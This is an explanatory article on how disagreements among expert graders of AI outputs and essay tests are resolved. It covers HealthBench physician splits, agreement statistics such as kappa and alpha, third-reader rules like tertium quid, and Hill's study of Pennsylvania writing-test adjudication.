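# Adjudication of disagreement among expert graders of AI outputs

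## What adjudication is, and how often expert graders of AI outputs disagree

Adjudication is any procedure that turns differing grades of one item into a final grade. Essay examiners, clinical-trial committees and radiologists use it because qualified people can reach different verdicts on the same item. Developers of AI systems now need it too, because they test models by having experts grade the output. Tasks such as giving medical advice or writing a research plan have no answer key, and the experts' grades are the closest substitute. When the experts disagree, someone has to decide which grade counts or whether to keep both.

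Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a baby. The response gives a dose per kilogram, lists the warning signs that call for a doctor, and ends by offering to calculate the exact amount if the parent provides the baby's weight. Two physicians grade it on whether it asks for the information needed to give safe advice. One marks the criterion met because of the closing offer. The other marks it not met because the response gave the dose before asking for the weight. Neither has made an obvious mistake, but the test requires a single grade.

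### Terms and procedures

A *grader* is a person who scores or labels an item; radiologists say "reader", and people who label data for AI say "rater" or "annotator". The fever answer is a *split item*, one on which the first graders differ. If both physicians had marked it met, it would be an *agreed item*. Agreed grades can still be wrong, because two graders can make the same mistake (a *concordant error*), which comparing their grades won't reveal. The *reference standard* is the set of final grades that evaluators treat as correct when they measure a system. Evaluators also use it to check an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades in place of people.

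In *third-reader resolution*, a third grader scores the item when the first two differ, and that grade is final. In *consensus discussion*, graders first grade alone, then discuss the items they disagree on until they agree. In a *Delphi round*, experts grade anonymously without discussion, see a summary of the group's grades and reasons, and may revise their grades. In the *nominal group technique*, graders hold a structured meeting in which they judge silently on their own, take turns speaking, clarify points and vote privately. Majority voting and averaging need no further contact between graders.

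Whoever runs the grading must also choose a *trigger threshold*, the size or kind of disagreement that sends an item to adjudication, and decide whether the adjudicator sees the earlier grades and reasons (*informed* adjudication) or not (*blind* adjudication). Informed adjudicators know what the dispute is about, but they risk *anchoring*, a pull toward a grade they have already seen. Discussion risks *dominance*, where one member settles the group's grade by status or insistence. The annotation workflow in *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of language models, sends any deadlock to a neutral expert so that the grade does not go to "whoever argues longer".

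Projects often use these procedures in sequence. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutoring systems, two annotators first discuss their disagreements, and a senior researcher decides if they still disagree. A later stage uses the majority of three votes. The senior researcher decides only when all three votes differ, which happened on 152 of 3,600 items.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

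Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same grade. It is easy to compute and easy to misread, because graders sometimes match by luck, and they match by luck very often when nearly every item earns the same grade. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each grader uses each grade. Then

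κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here are two invented tests, each with the same two physicians grading 100 answers.

| | Test 1: most answers good | Test 2: half the answers good |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians mark "met" | 82 | 42 |
| Both mark "not met" | 2 | 42 |
| Only the first marks "met" | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second marks "met" | 8 | 8 |
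| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Alpha | 0.12 | 0.68 |

In the first test, each physician passes 90 of the 100 answers. If each had picked those 90 at random, they would be expected to agree on 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The physicians' 84% is barely better than that. Of the 18 answers that at least one of them failed, both failed only two, so they hardly agree on the bad answers, which matter most in a safety test.

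Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same grades were assigned to the items at random. With two graders and no missing grades, it is close to kappa. Its advantage is that it can handle any number of graders, missing grades, and ordered scales on which a disagreement between 2 and 3 should count less than one between 2 and 5.

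*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) gives an alpha of 0.80 as the conventional threshold for good agreement. But Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten researchers who do such work, and found no clear answer to what counts as good agreement. Their interviewees often pursued high agreement anyway, because outsiders expect it.

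Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, had three language models classify grading criteria as factual, procedural or normative. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so kappa, in a version for more than two graders, was about 0.43.

### HealthBench: physicians split on more than a fifth of cases

HealthBench is a test of medical chatbot answers that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote the grading criteria, and a language model, GPT-4.1, applies them. To check that model, OpenAI also had physicians grade answers by hand. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed these grades, which comprise 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs a conversation and a chatbot answer with one of 34 criteria, which the physician marks as met or not met.

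The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance alone would give about 65% agreement, and a rough calculation puts kappa somewhat below 0.4. HealthBench calls these 34 the consensus criteria, so the physicians disagreed this often while applying criteria that their colleagues had endorsed. The rate varied by subject, from 19.2% on whether an answer hedged properly to 30.0% on whether it sought missing context, which was the issue in the fever question.

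To see whether some physicians were harsher than others, Borgohain and Mariathas coded each grade as 1 or 0 and estimated how much of the variation in grades came from the physician and how much from the criterion. The physician accounted for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving a residual of 81.8% that neither explained. Seven physicians had unusual pass rates, but dropping their votes lowered the overall split rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so searching for bad graders would have done almost nothing to reduce disagreement. The criterion affected whether an answer passed, but it accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

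Not all of the 81.8% residual is disagreement. Some answers meet a criterion and others fail it, and physicians often agree on which do. The statistical model has no term for the individual case, so these differences between answers also count toward the residual. The published figures allow a rough separation of the two. Two physicians grading the same case differ about 22% of the time, which for grades of 0 and 1 means a variance between graders of about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. By this estimate, a little under 60% of all the variance comes from physicians differing over the same case for reasons other than general leniency, and a bit over 20% comes from real differences between answers.

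Even the disagreement proper mixes stable differences between graders with temporary ones. One physician may always want the question before the dose, and would grade the fever answer the same way next month. Another may have skimmed the closing line at the end of a long session and would grade it differently in the morning. Borgohain and Mariathas call the first pattern noise and the second occasion noise, terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Telling them apart requires showing the same physician the same case twice, which HealthBench did not do. When pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, they repeated their own earlier reading of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. From that figure, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the residual. This is a guess based on another field, and the data to replace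 it rarely exist. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which 56 reported whether annotators agreed with themselves.

Missing context and ambiguous phrasing stood out as a cause of disagreement in HealthBench. A separate group of physicians had tagged part of the benchmark by the kind of uncertainty in each conversation, which gave 8,526 cases to compare. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with this reducible uncertainty and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. Where medicine itself had no settled answer, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases, about the same as with no uncertainty. This may be because physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should admit it.

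Borgohain and Mariathas play down the practical size of the effect because the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits. But variance explained makes effects on a yes-or-no outcome look small. If better-written conversations brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, about three in ten of the splits in this subset would disappear. That assumes the missing information causes the splits, which a comparison of tags cannot prove.

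If we could predict which items graders will disagree on, only those would need a second grader, but the results are discouraging. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen item with disagreement a higher score than a randomly chosen item with agreement. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that used surface features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion reached 0.58. Embeddings, lists of numbers that encode the meaning of a text, reached 0.485, which is no better than chance. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast this with an earlier study of eye scans, where a model predicted expert disagreement with an AUC of 0.78. Open-ended medical answers apparently lack such visible signs of difficulty, and the only dependable way to find the disagreements is to have two experts grade every item.

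### Four sources of a split

The fever answer could have split for four quite different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

The second physician may have overlooked the closing offer, a slip that a second look corrects. Or the criterion may not specify whether an offer at the end counts as asking. In that case, whoever wrote the rubric should clarify it, because an adjudicator's ruling on this one answer won't settle the question for later ones. Information may also be missing. If the parent never mentioned the baby's age or symptoms, the graders have to assume them, and their assumptions may differ. Finally, both physicians may have read everything and understood the criterion the same way, but still disagree about how much risk a parent can safely take while waiting for a reply. That is a defensible difference of judgment, and there is probably no single right grade.

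Harvey and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions, which they call error, ambiguity, impossibility and subjectivity, and add a fifth source of disagreement, grading by the wrong kind of person. They warn that managers tend to treat every low-agreement label as an error. In one study they cite, managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many annotators' work and refusing to pay them, which cannot help if the instructions caused the disagreement.

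The best evidence on how common each source of disagreement is comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which ten AI safety researchers graded research proposals written by a language model, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their differences. Another language model sorted 129 disagreements from the transcripts by main cause, so the shares are approximate. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, a slip that a short conversation could perhaps clear up. In 6% the text confused both researchers, in 5% it was unclear how far the proposal had to answer its prompt, and in 9% one researcher did not know of relevant earlier work. Two larger groups, 44% in total, look like defensible differences rather than mistakes: in 23% the researchers had different expectations about how the experiments would turn out, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty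 differently. The rest fitted no category. The proportions may well differ for medical answers.

### What evaluators do with their splits

OpenAI does not adjudicate the HealthBench splits. It keeps both physicians' grades in the data and tests whether the GPT-4.1 grader agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other, which it does. The model's macro F1, an accuracy score that gives "met" and "not met" grades equal weight, was 0.709. HealthBench describes the disagreement as "inherent in the exercise". Keeping both grades represents expert opinion honestly, but 94.1% of the cases have exactly two graders, so nearly every split is a one-to-one tie. In a tie, the model always contradicts one of the physicians, and the score doesn't show whether it made an error or took a reasonable minority view.

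*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from the same company, tested models on work from 44 occupations. Experts compared a model's deliverable with a human professional's without being told which was which, and three experts graded each sample. The published result is a win rate, so if two experts prefer the model's work and one prefers the human's, the tally gains two wins and a loss. This is the right treatment for a question such as whose work clients would prefer, but it suits factual questions less well. If only one of three lawyers notices that a contract clause is invalid, the two who missed it outvote the one who is right.

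Pairs of GDPval experts agreed 70.8% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one expert calls a tie. Two experts choosing at random would score at least 50%, so agreement corrected for chance cannot exceed about 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues say they leave out kappa and alpha because their grades are ordinal, but alpha has a version for ordinal data.

Baig and colleagues tried to settle disagreements by having pairs of researchers discuss their grades. Across all confidence levels, agreement with researchers outside the pair was 53% before discussion and 49% after. The headline rise from 53% to 68% comes from comparing all grades before discussion with only the strongly confident grades after it. Among strongly confident grades alone, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, with only 65 comparisons after discussion. Averaging a confident researcher's first score with the partner's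 gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging could not, at least for researchers who ended up confident. The finished benchmark drops every pair of proposals with a score gap of less than two points, leaving 92 pairs with an estimated 77% human agreement. Removing the doubtful cases makes the test cleaner but narrower.

*EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, uses third-reader resolution. Two raters grade each output and submit their ratings before seeing each other's, and a third rater decides every requirement on which they differ. The project calls the result the "human consensus", although the result on those requirements is one person's decision.

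Disagreement can also be rare from the start. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, three raters were unanimous on 99.7% of criteria after the designers had narrowed the list to factual, quantitative and structural requirements. This suggests that rubrics matter more than one reading of the HealthBench analysis implies. The HealthBench criteria are probably too much alike to show the effect. Three models classed about 70% of them as normative, meaning that they call for a value judgment, and an analysis confined to such criteria cannot show what happens when graders only have to check whether a figure is correct.

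### Three yardsticks for a procedure

Every adjudication procedure produces a final grade, so producing one is not evidence that the procedure works. To judge a procedure, it helps to ask whether a second panel would reach the same grade, whether the grade is correct, and how much the procedure cost.

Reproducibility is the most neglected of these, because testing it means convening the experts again. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a small scale. Panels of two South African specialists scored AI diagnoses of hospital patients from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and second panels re-scored 30 of them. The two sets of scores matched exactly only 30% to 37% of the time, depending on the quality. Of the diagnoses that the first panels had judged dangerous to the patient, the second panels rated 16.7% at least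 three points safer. That percentage is based on only some of the 30 cases, and the second panels saw the first panels' conclusions but not the full patient file, so missing information may again explain part of the gap. Even so, the results show that a panel's grade can't be assumed to be reproducible.

Measuring graders' accuracy requires a reference outside the panel, such as a biopsy result or the patient's later course. Agreement among graders does not establish accuracy. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made LLM judges agree more with each other but no more with people. An adjudicator's ruling does not establish accuracy either. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (2026) that evaluators should treat the ruling as one more expert's opinion, since a different adjudicator might have ruled the other way.

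If each expert has a 60% chance of siding with the majority on every item in a test, an expert who takes that test will score about 60% against the majority's grades. The chance of getting 80 or more items right out of 100 is about 1 in 60,000. Flipping a coin would score about 50%, so the test barely distinguishes expertise from guessing, because the experts disagree so often about the answers. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority label about 95% of the time where the five were unanimous, and 63% where they had split three to two. On one finding, whether the image showed a medical support device, radiologists beat the AI models by more than 20 points on the unanimous images and lost to them narrowly on the divided ones. Pooling the two groups would have made the models and radiologists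 look closer than they are. Elangovan and colleagues advise reporting results separately by how far the experts agreed, which is possible only if the original grades are kept after adjudication.

No test comparable to a biopsy can show which grade of the fever answer is correct. When there is no outside truth to check against, an evaluator can measure only reproducibility and cost, and the choice of procedure depends more on what the grade is for.

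Most of the cost of grading and adjudication is expert time. A single GDPval comparison took over an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. In the TASTE project, researchers spent 90 minutes grading five prompts individually and another 60 minutes discussing them. Adjudicating only the cases where graders disagree takes much less work than getting another opinion on everything. For HealthBench, a third opinion on only the cases where physicians disagreed would have added about 6,600 judgments to the original 60,896, or 11%, compared with some 29,500 for a third opinion on every case. When a grade is either met or not met, the third vote always breaks the tie, but it doesn't show whether a fourth physician would have voted the same way.

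## Essay tests: how a third reader's score is combined with the first two

On a large writing test, two readers score each essay separately. If their scores match or nearly match, the testing agency averages or adds them. If the scores are too far apart, the agency has a third reader score the essay. Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, regards this third reading as an important part of scoring. The agency needs a rule for combining the three scores into one.

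### Five resolution rules

Suppose one reader gives an essay a 2 and another gives it a 4. These scores are x₁ and x₂, and the third reader's score is x₃. The table shows the essay's final score under four common rules, first when x₃ is 3 and then when it is 4.

| Rule | Final score | If x₃ = 3 | If x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater mean | (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Parity | (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) / 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
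| Tertium quid | average of x₃ and whichever of x₁ and x₂ is nearer to it | 2.5 or 3.5 | 4 |
| Expert judgment | x₃ alone | 3 | 4 |

The rater mean method uses no third reading. Parity gives all three readers' scores equal weight. Under *tertium quid* (Latin for "third something"), the agency pairs the third score with the closer of the original two and drops the other. If the third score is exactly halfway between them, as 3 is here, the agency needs a tie-break. It might pair the 3 with the higher score, which favors the student, or use the 3 alone. Under expert judgment, a senior reader's score replaces both originals.

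The remaining rule, discussion, has no formula, so the two original readers could settle on 2, 3 or 4, depending partly on who is more insistent.

If the third reader gives a 4, the final score ranges from 3 to 4, depending on the rule. With a pass mark of 3.5, the student passes under tertium quid and expert judgment but fails under rater mean and parity.

Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared the final scores produced by four of the more common rules for resolving disagreements between readers, taken from a national survey of testing agencies. Some rules gave higher interrater reliability, meaning more consistent scores between readers, and the choice of rule could change the percentage of papers that passed. They also found that some rules may inflate reliability.

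The expert's score alone is more accurate than the parity average of all three scores only if the expert is much better than the other two readers. Suppose the readers' errors are independent, with a variance of 1 for each ordinary reader and v for the expert. The parity score then has an error variance of (2 + v)/9, which is larger than v only if v is below 1/4, so the expert's typical error must be less than half the size of an ordinary reader's. The case for using the expert's score alone is stronger if the ordinary readers share a bias, such as a preference for long essays, because averaging their scores does not remove it.

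### The two closest scores

Chemists face the same problem when two measurements of a material disagree. *On the Conditional Distribution of the Mean of the Two Closest* (Visagie and Lombard, 2019) describes a procedure for measuring the ash content of coal. A laboratory takes two readings and averages them if they are close. If they are not, it takes a third and averages that with the nearer of the original two, as in tertium quid. The reasoning is that the reading nearer to the third is less likely to contain a large error.

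That reasoning holds if somebody blundered. It fails if all the readers are merely imprecise, and some algebra shows why. Suppose each score equals the essay's true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Let M be the mean of all three scores, d the gap between the original two, and U the amount by which the third score exceeds the average of the original two. The tertium quid score is then

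T = M + U/6 + d/4, if the third score is above the midpoint of the original two

T = M + U/6 − d/4, if it is below

For the essay with scores of 2, 4 and 4, M is 3.33, U is 1 and d is 2, so T = 3.33 + 0.17 + 0.5 = 4. M is the parity score, the plain mean of the three scores. The other two terms always have the same sign, so they never cancel, and they move T further from M as the gap widens. When errors are normally distributed, the plain mean is the best way to combine the readings (Crow, 1964, *The Statistical Construction of a Single Standard from Several Available Standards*), so the other two terms only add error.

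If a single reader's mean squared error is 1, that of parity is 1/3 and that of rater mean is 1/2, whatever the gap between the first two readers. For tertium quid it is about 0.375 + 0.081d + 0.0625d², where d is the gap in standard deviations. The error is 0.79 at a gap of two standard deviations and exceeds that of a single reader beyond a gap of about 2.6. Agencies call a third reader only when the gap is wide, which is when tertium quid does worst if no reader has blundered.

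If readers' errors are normally distributed, the gap between two scores gives no information about how accurate their average is. Two readers who miss by the same amount in opposite directions produce a wide gap, but their average is exactly right. Readers can also agree because both scored the essay a point too high, which leaves the average a point too high. With normal errors, these cases balance out.

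Visagie and Lombard studied the distribution of results for samples whose first two readings were far apart. With normal errors, the results formed two humps, one on each side of the truth, so the estimate was more likely to miss by a moderate amount than to be close to the true value. With Laplace errors, which are extreme more often, the results formed a single hump centered on the true value. The Laplace distribution fitted 199 pairs of ash readings somewhat better, though one data set is not enough to be sure. The difference can matter because buyers often pay for coal by its ash content, and a 1% penalty on a large batch could come to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

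Some laboratories always take three readings and average the closest two. Seth (1950) and Lieblein (1952) worked out the statistics of this method. With normal errors of unit variance, its mean squared error is 1/2 + √3/(4π), or about 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the average of just two readings. Taking a third reading and discarding the odd one out is therefore less accurate, on average, than stopping at two.

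The ranking of the rules reverses when a reader blunders. The table gives each rule's typical error (root mean squared error), in units of a reader's standard deviation, when one of the original readers misunderstood the essay and scored it four standard deviations too high. It assumes that the third reader is only as good as the others.

| Rule | No blunder, any gap | No blunder, original scores 2 apart | One original reader blundered by 4 |
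|---|---|---|---|
| Rater mean | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Parity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| Tertium quid | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Expert judgment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tertium quid handles the blunder well because the third reader's score is closer to the careful reader's about 95% of the time. But for it to beat parity on essays with a gap of two standard deviations, roughly a quarter of those essays would have to contain a blunder of this size. An agency could estimate the actual share by having a panel reread a sample of the essays its readers disagreed on and separate blunders from differences of judgment. Without that estimate, the agency would be guessing which rule to use.

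Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, compared rules for discarding readings to insurance. They reduce accuracy when all the readings are good, but protect against a spurious one. With three ordinary readings, tertium quid has an error variance 78% higher than that of parity. Anscombe's own rules discard a reading only if it lies more than a fixed multiple of the standard deviation from the average, so they keep every score in most ordinary sets.

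Crow preferred to keep every reading and give the middle one more weight. With three scores, the weights can be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so scores of 2, 4 and 4 become 3.5. When the errors are normal, this raises the variance by only about 2% over parity. It gives limited protection against a blunder of four standard deviations, lowering the typical error from 1.45 under parity to about 1.3.

People are also bad at spotting blunders by eye. Crow cites a calculation that in 10% of samples of three readings from a normal distribution, the larger of the two gaps between neighboring readings is at least 16 times the smaller. Chance therefore regularly produces two close scores and one distant one, which people can mistake for two sound readers and one careless one.

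### Why agreement rises after resolution

Two readers who assign scores from 1 to 4 at random, without reading the essays, will give the same score 25% of the time. If the agency calls in a third random reader whenever they differ and keeps the closest pair of scores, the third score will match one of the first two half the time, so the final pair will agree exactly on 62.5% of essays. If the agency counts scores within one point as agreement, the final pair will always agree even though the scores are still random, because any three scores on a four-point scale include at least two within a point of each other.

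With real readers, some of the rise in reliability is genuine because the third reading catches blunders, but part of it comes from selecting the two closest scores. For three normally distributed readings, the average gap between the closest two is 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 for two readings taken at random. Resolution can therefore inflate reliability artificially, as Johnson and colleagues warned. Kappa does not correct for this because it assumes that each reader scored independently, whereas the agency chose the pair because the two scores were close.

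This effect may explain a mixed result from a writing test for professionals, in which tertium quid did better than the rater mean and parity methods on reliability but worse on unidimensionality, the degree to which the scores reflect a single underlying skill. A rule that discards the discordant score tends to raise reliability whether or not that score was wrong. The safest practice is to report agreement on the original scores, before adjudication.

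### Odd profiles that a discrepancy rule misses

A third reader can only help with essays that the agency flags. Suppose two readers score an essay on four qualities, and one gives 4, 4, 2, 2 while the other gives 3, 3, 3, 3. The totals are equal and the scores on each quality differ by only one point, so most rules would not flag the essay, even though the first reader found clear strengths and weaknesses and the second found the writing even.

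To find such cases, test analysts use a statistical model that predicts each score. In simplified form it is

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − λ − δ − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability that a reader gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. The student's ability is θ, the reader's severity is λ, the difficulty of the quality being scored is δ, and τ_k is the difficulty of moving up to score k. Each additional unit of severity divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.7. *Person fit* measures how closely a student's actual scores match the model's predictions, and somebody should review a profile with poor fit.

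Myford and Wolfe (2002), in *When raters disagree, then what*, used this kind of analysis on the April 1997 scoring session of the Test of Spoken English and found that the test's third-rater procedure had not caught all the anomalous ratings. They concluded that calling a third rater for obvious disagreements was worthwhile, but that a fit analysis could identify the suspect profiles this procedure missed, which could then go to an expert before the agency released the scores.

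The choice of resolution rule also affects person fit. *Exploring the Impacts of Different Score Resolution Procedures on Person Fit* (Wind and Walker, 2020) compared tertium quid, parity, the testing program's own rule and no resolution on data from two writing assessments. Person fit differed substantially among the four, so the choice influenced how far each student's estimated achievement could be trusted.

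Wind and Walker's *A Model-Data-Fit-Informed Approach to Score Resolution in Performance Assessments* uses a simulation to compare the usual agreement rule with one based on model-data fit. Each of the 5,000 simulated students had 30 multiple-choice answers and one piece of writing, which two of 50 raters scored from 0 to 4 on four qualities. In some conditions, 5% or 10% of the students had odd profiles. Half of these students had uneven skills, while the other half had normal skills but received out-of-order scores from one rater.

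The agreement rule added a third rater when the first two scores differed by at least two points, then kept the two raters whose scores were closest. Afterwards, 70% to 82% of the students with an erratic rater still had misfitting profiles. The alternative method flagged students whose ratings fit the model poorly, took the new rating from a rater with good fit and moderate severity, and kept whichever original rating was closer to the model's prediction. With this method, only 1% to 2% of the students with an erratic rater still had misfitting profiles. Most students with uneven skills still misfitted under both methods, which is correct because their profiles reflected real differences in skill.

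The simulation somewhat favors the second method, because Wind and Walker generated the scores from the same model they used to judge them, and real raters may not fit that model as well. But the weakness of the agreement rule does not depend on this. In one of their examples, the raters disagreed on three of four qualities before resolution and agreed on all four afterward, yet the student's final profile was further from the expected shape than before.

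### The same procedure in AI evaluations

AI evaluators often ask for a yes-or-no grade, which makes several of the essay rules equivalent. When the first two graders disagree, the third has to match one of them, so tertium quid, expert judgment and a majority vote all return the third grader's answer. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, parity gives 0.33 or 0.67 and rater mean gives 0.5, so both scores still show that the graders disagreed.

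*SafeTutors* used resolution unevenly across its benchmark. Its final step, calling in a senior researcher, is expert judgment. Two undergraduates labeled every test question for scientific soundness. Doctoral students then checked whether each question targeted the kind of harm it was written for, but a second doctoral student read only 30% of those items, so one reader's mistake could go uncorrected on the other 70%.

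Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* warns that when only some responses get a second reading, resolving the discrepancies threatens fair interpretation of the scores, because professional standards call for comparable treatment of all test takers. The same problem arises in comparing AI models if evaluators double-grade more of one model's answers than another's.

Unlike essay tests, SafeTutors used a third reviewer to decide only the items that both graders had marked unsure. The graders, two doctoral students, labeled 900 single responses and 300 longer conversations from three of the tested models as safe, unsafe or unsure, with a kappa of 0.76, and discussed their disagreements. Adding an "unsure" option takes little extra work and can find hard cases that a discrepancy rule would miss because the two labels match. When labels from different stages of the project conflicted,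 the senior researcher reviewed all 57 items, removed 21, and kept 36 with a flag in the data.

In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu (2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could classify severe gum disease by its stage, rate of progression and extent. Two specialists classified 105 patients from complete charts and X-rays, and their full classifications matched for 93. They discussed the other 12 and settled 5. A third specialist with more experience made binding decisions on the remaining 7.

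This third specialist had the final word on the hardest cases but the least information of the experts. The specialist's institution did not have permission to see the patient records, so the specialist read only the short summaries that the researchers had prepared for the AI models. All three models agreed with the specialist on all 7 cases. This is only somewhat reassuring about the models, because they and the specialist had read the same summaries and might have missed the same things.

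Kızıltoprak and colleagues checked how much the adjudication mattered by recalculating each model's kappa for disease stage against different reference standards.

| Reference standard | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final adjudicated classification | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Same, without the 7 cases the third specialist decided | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| First specialist alone | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
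| Second specialist alone | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Leaving out the 7 cases changed little. Replacing the adjudicated classification with either specialist's own lowered every model's kappa by about 0.1. The two specialists had a kappa of 0.79 with each other, so a model that matches the final classification almost perfectly will score higher than the specialists did against each other. Some of that difference is probably real, because discussion and a third opinion remove individual mistakes. The rest could come from how the panel resolved disagreements. Separating the two effects would take a second panel working from the full records.

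## Pennsylvania's writing test: how large a disagreement should trigger another reading

An agency has to decide how large a disagreement between two readers should trigger a third reading. A tighter rule sends more essays back to readers, which costs more but should make the final scores more accurate. Hill used essays by Pennsylvania students to check whether tighter rules improve accuracy.

More than 1,500 students each wrote four essays. Two teams of three readers scored every essay independently, giving 1 to 4 points on each of five qualities, so two readers' scores add up to between 10 and 40. Hill provisionally set the pass mark at 25. Because every essay already had three readings from each team, Hill could try any rule for when to use the third reading, work out the grade each team would have given, and count how often the teams' verdicts differed, an unusually direct test of reproducibility.

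### Re-reading every disagreement

Hill began with the two extremes: no third readings, and a third reading whenever two readers differed on any quality.

| | No third readings | Third reading after any difference |
|---|---|---|
| Essays read a third time | 0% | 79% |
| Correlation between the teams' totals | .85 | .85 |
| Average difference between the totals | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Totals within 2 points of each other | 56% | 68% |
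| Passed by one team, failed by the other | 14.0% | 13.3% |

The rule flagged so many essays because readers had to differ on only one of the five qualities. If readers match on each quality 73% of the time, and the matches are independent, they match on all five only 21% of the time.

Only the share of totals within 2 points improved much, and most of that improvement is an artifact. After a third reading, the two scores that counted on each quality nearly always matched, so the totals were nearly always even, and even totals are more often within 2 points of each other. When Hill rounded the odd totals in the first column up to the next even number, the share within 2 points rose from 56% to 64%. Hill concluded that, at least under this study's conditions, one could not recommend adjudication as a general process.

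The way the rule used the third score was probably part of the problem. If teams that average two readings correlate at .85, the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts about .89 for teams that average three, and pass/fail conflicts should fall to around 11%. The even totals suggest that the rule instead paired the third score with whichever original it matched, which loses most of that gain.

### Rules aimed at the pass mark

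Hill then tried rules that spend third readings only where they could change the result.

| Rule for a single essay | Read a third time | Failed by both teams | Passed by only one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if both readers pass it | 0% | 33% | 18% |
| Pass if either reader passes it | 0% | 18% | 14% |
| If one reader passes it and the other fails it, the third decides | 18% | 26% | 13% |
| If the total is 21 to 24, add the two highest scores | 19% | 18% | 12% |

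Both rules with third readings need about a quarter of the extra work of the any-difference rule and leave no more conflicts than that rule does. The 21-to-24 rule looks best, but it can only raise grades, because it re-reads only essays that have narrowly failed and keeps the two highest scores. Fewer essays then fail, which leaves the teams fewer failures to disagree about, and kappa corrects for that. Calculated from Hill's rounded percentages, kappa is about 0.70 when the third reader decides split verdicts, 0.67 under the 21-to-24 rule, and 0.63 under both rules without third readings.

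Conflicts persist near the pass mark because a small error by the readers can change the result. If an essay deserves a score 0.2 points above the mark and each reader's error has a standard deviation of 0.7, a team that averages two readings passes it 66% of the time. Two such teams therefore reach conflicting decisions 45% of the time, and averaging three readings lowers that only to 43%.

Pennsylvania planned to judge each student on three essays and require 75 of 120 points to pass, so Hill picked three essays per student and repeated the comparison. Without any third readings, the conflict rate was about 9%, compared with 14% on one essay. Third readings made almost no further difference. Hill tried five rules, some of which required re-reading as many as 28% of essays, and the teams disagreed on between 146 and 150 of the 1,719 students under every rule.

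The gain from three essays is close to what would be expected from averaging, since readers' errors partly cancel across essays and 14% divided by the square root of three is 8%. Three essays require six readings per student instead of two. Six readings of one essay would cancel the readers' errors about as well, but would not show how the student writes on another topic. An evaluator who wants an overall score for an AI model, rather than a verdict on each answer, should usually use spare expert time to grade more answers.

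The rule that needed the fewest third readings, apart from rules that used none, required them for all three essays of students whose total was 71 to 74, or 7% of essays. Hill thought this impractical for essays on paper, because staff would have to find each student's three scripts, but straightforward for essays scored on a computer. AI evaluators keep their outputs as files, so they don't have this problem.

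### Why a wide gap is a poor guide to error

As the coal and essay examples showed, with normal errors the gap between two scores gives no information about how wrong their average is. The proof is short. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two readers' errors, m the error of their average, and d the gap between their scores. Then

e₁² + e₂² = 2m² + d²/2

If the errors are independent and normal with the same standard deviation σ, the probability of any pair of errors is proportional to exp(−(e₁² + e₂²)/2σ²). Substituting the right-hand side splits this into one factor that contains only m and another that contains only d. The probability of any given m is therefore the same whatever d is.

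Suppose two essays both deserve a 3, and σ is 0.7. The readers agree exactly on one essay and differ by two points on the other.

| | Scores with the right average | Scores with an average half a point too low |
|---|---|---|
| Readers agree | 3 and 3 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0 | 0.5 |
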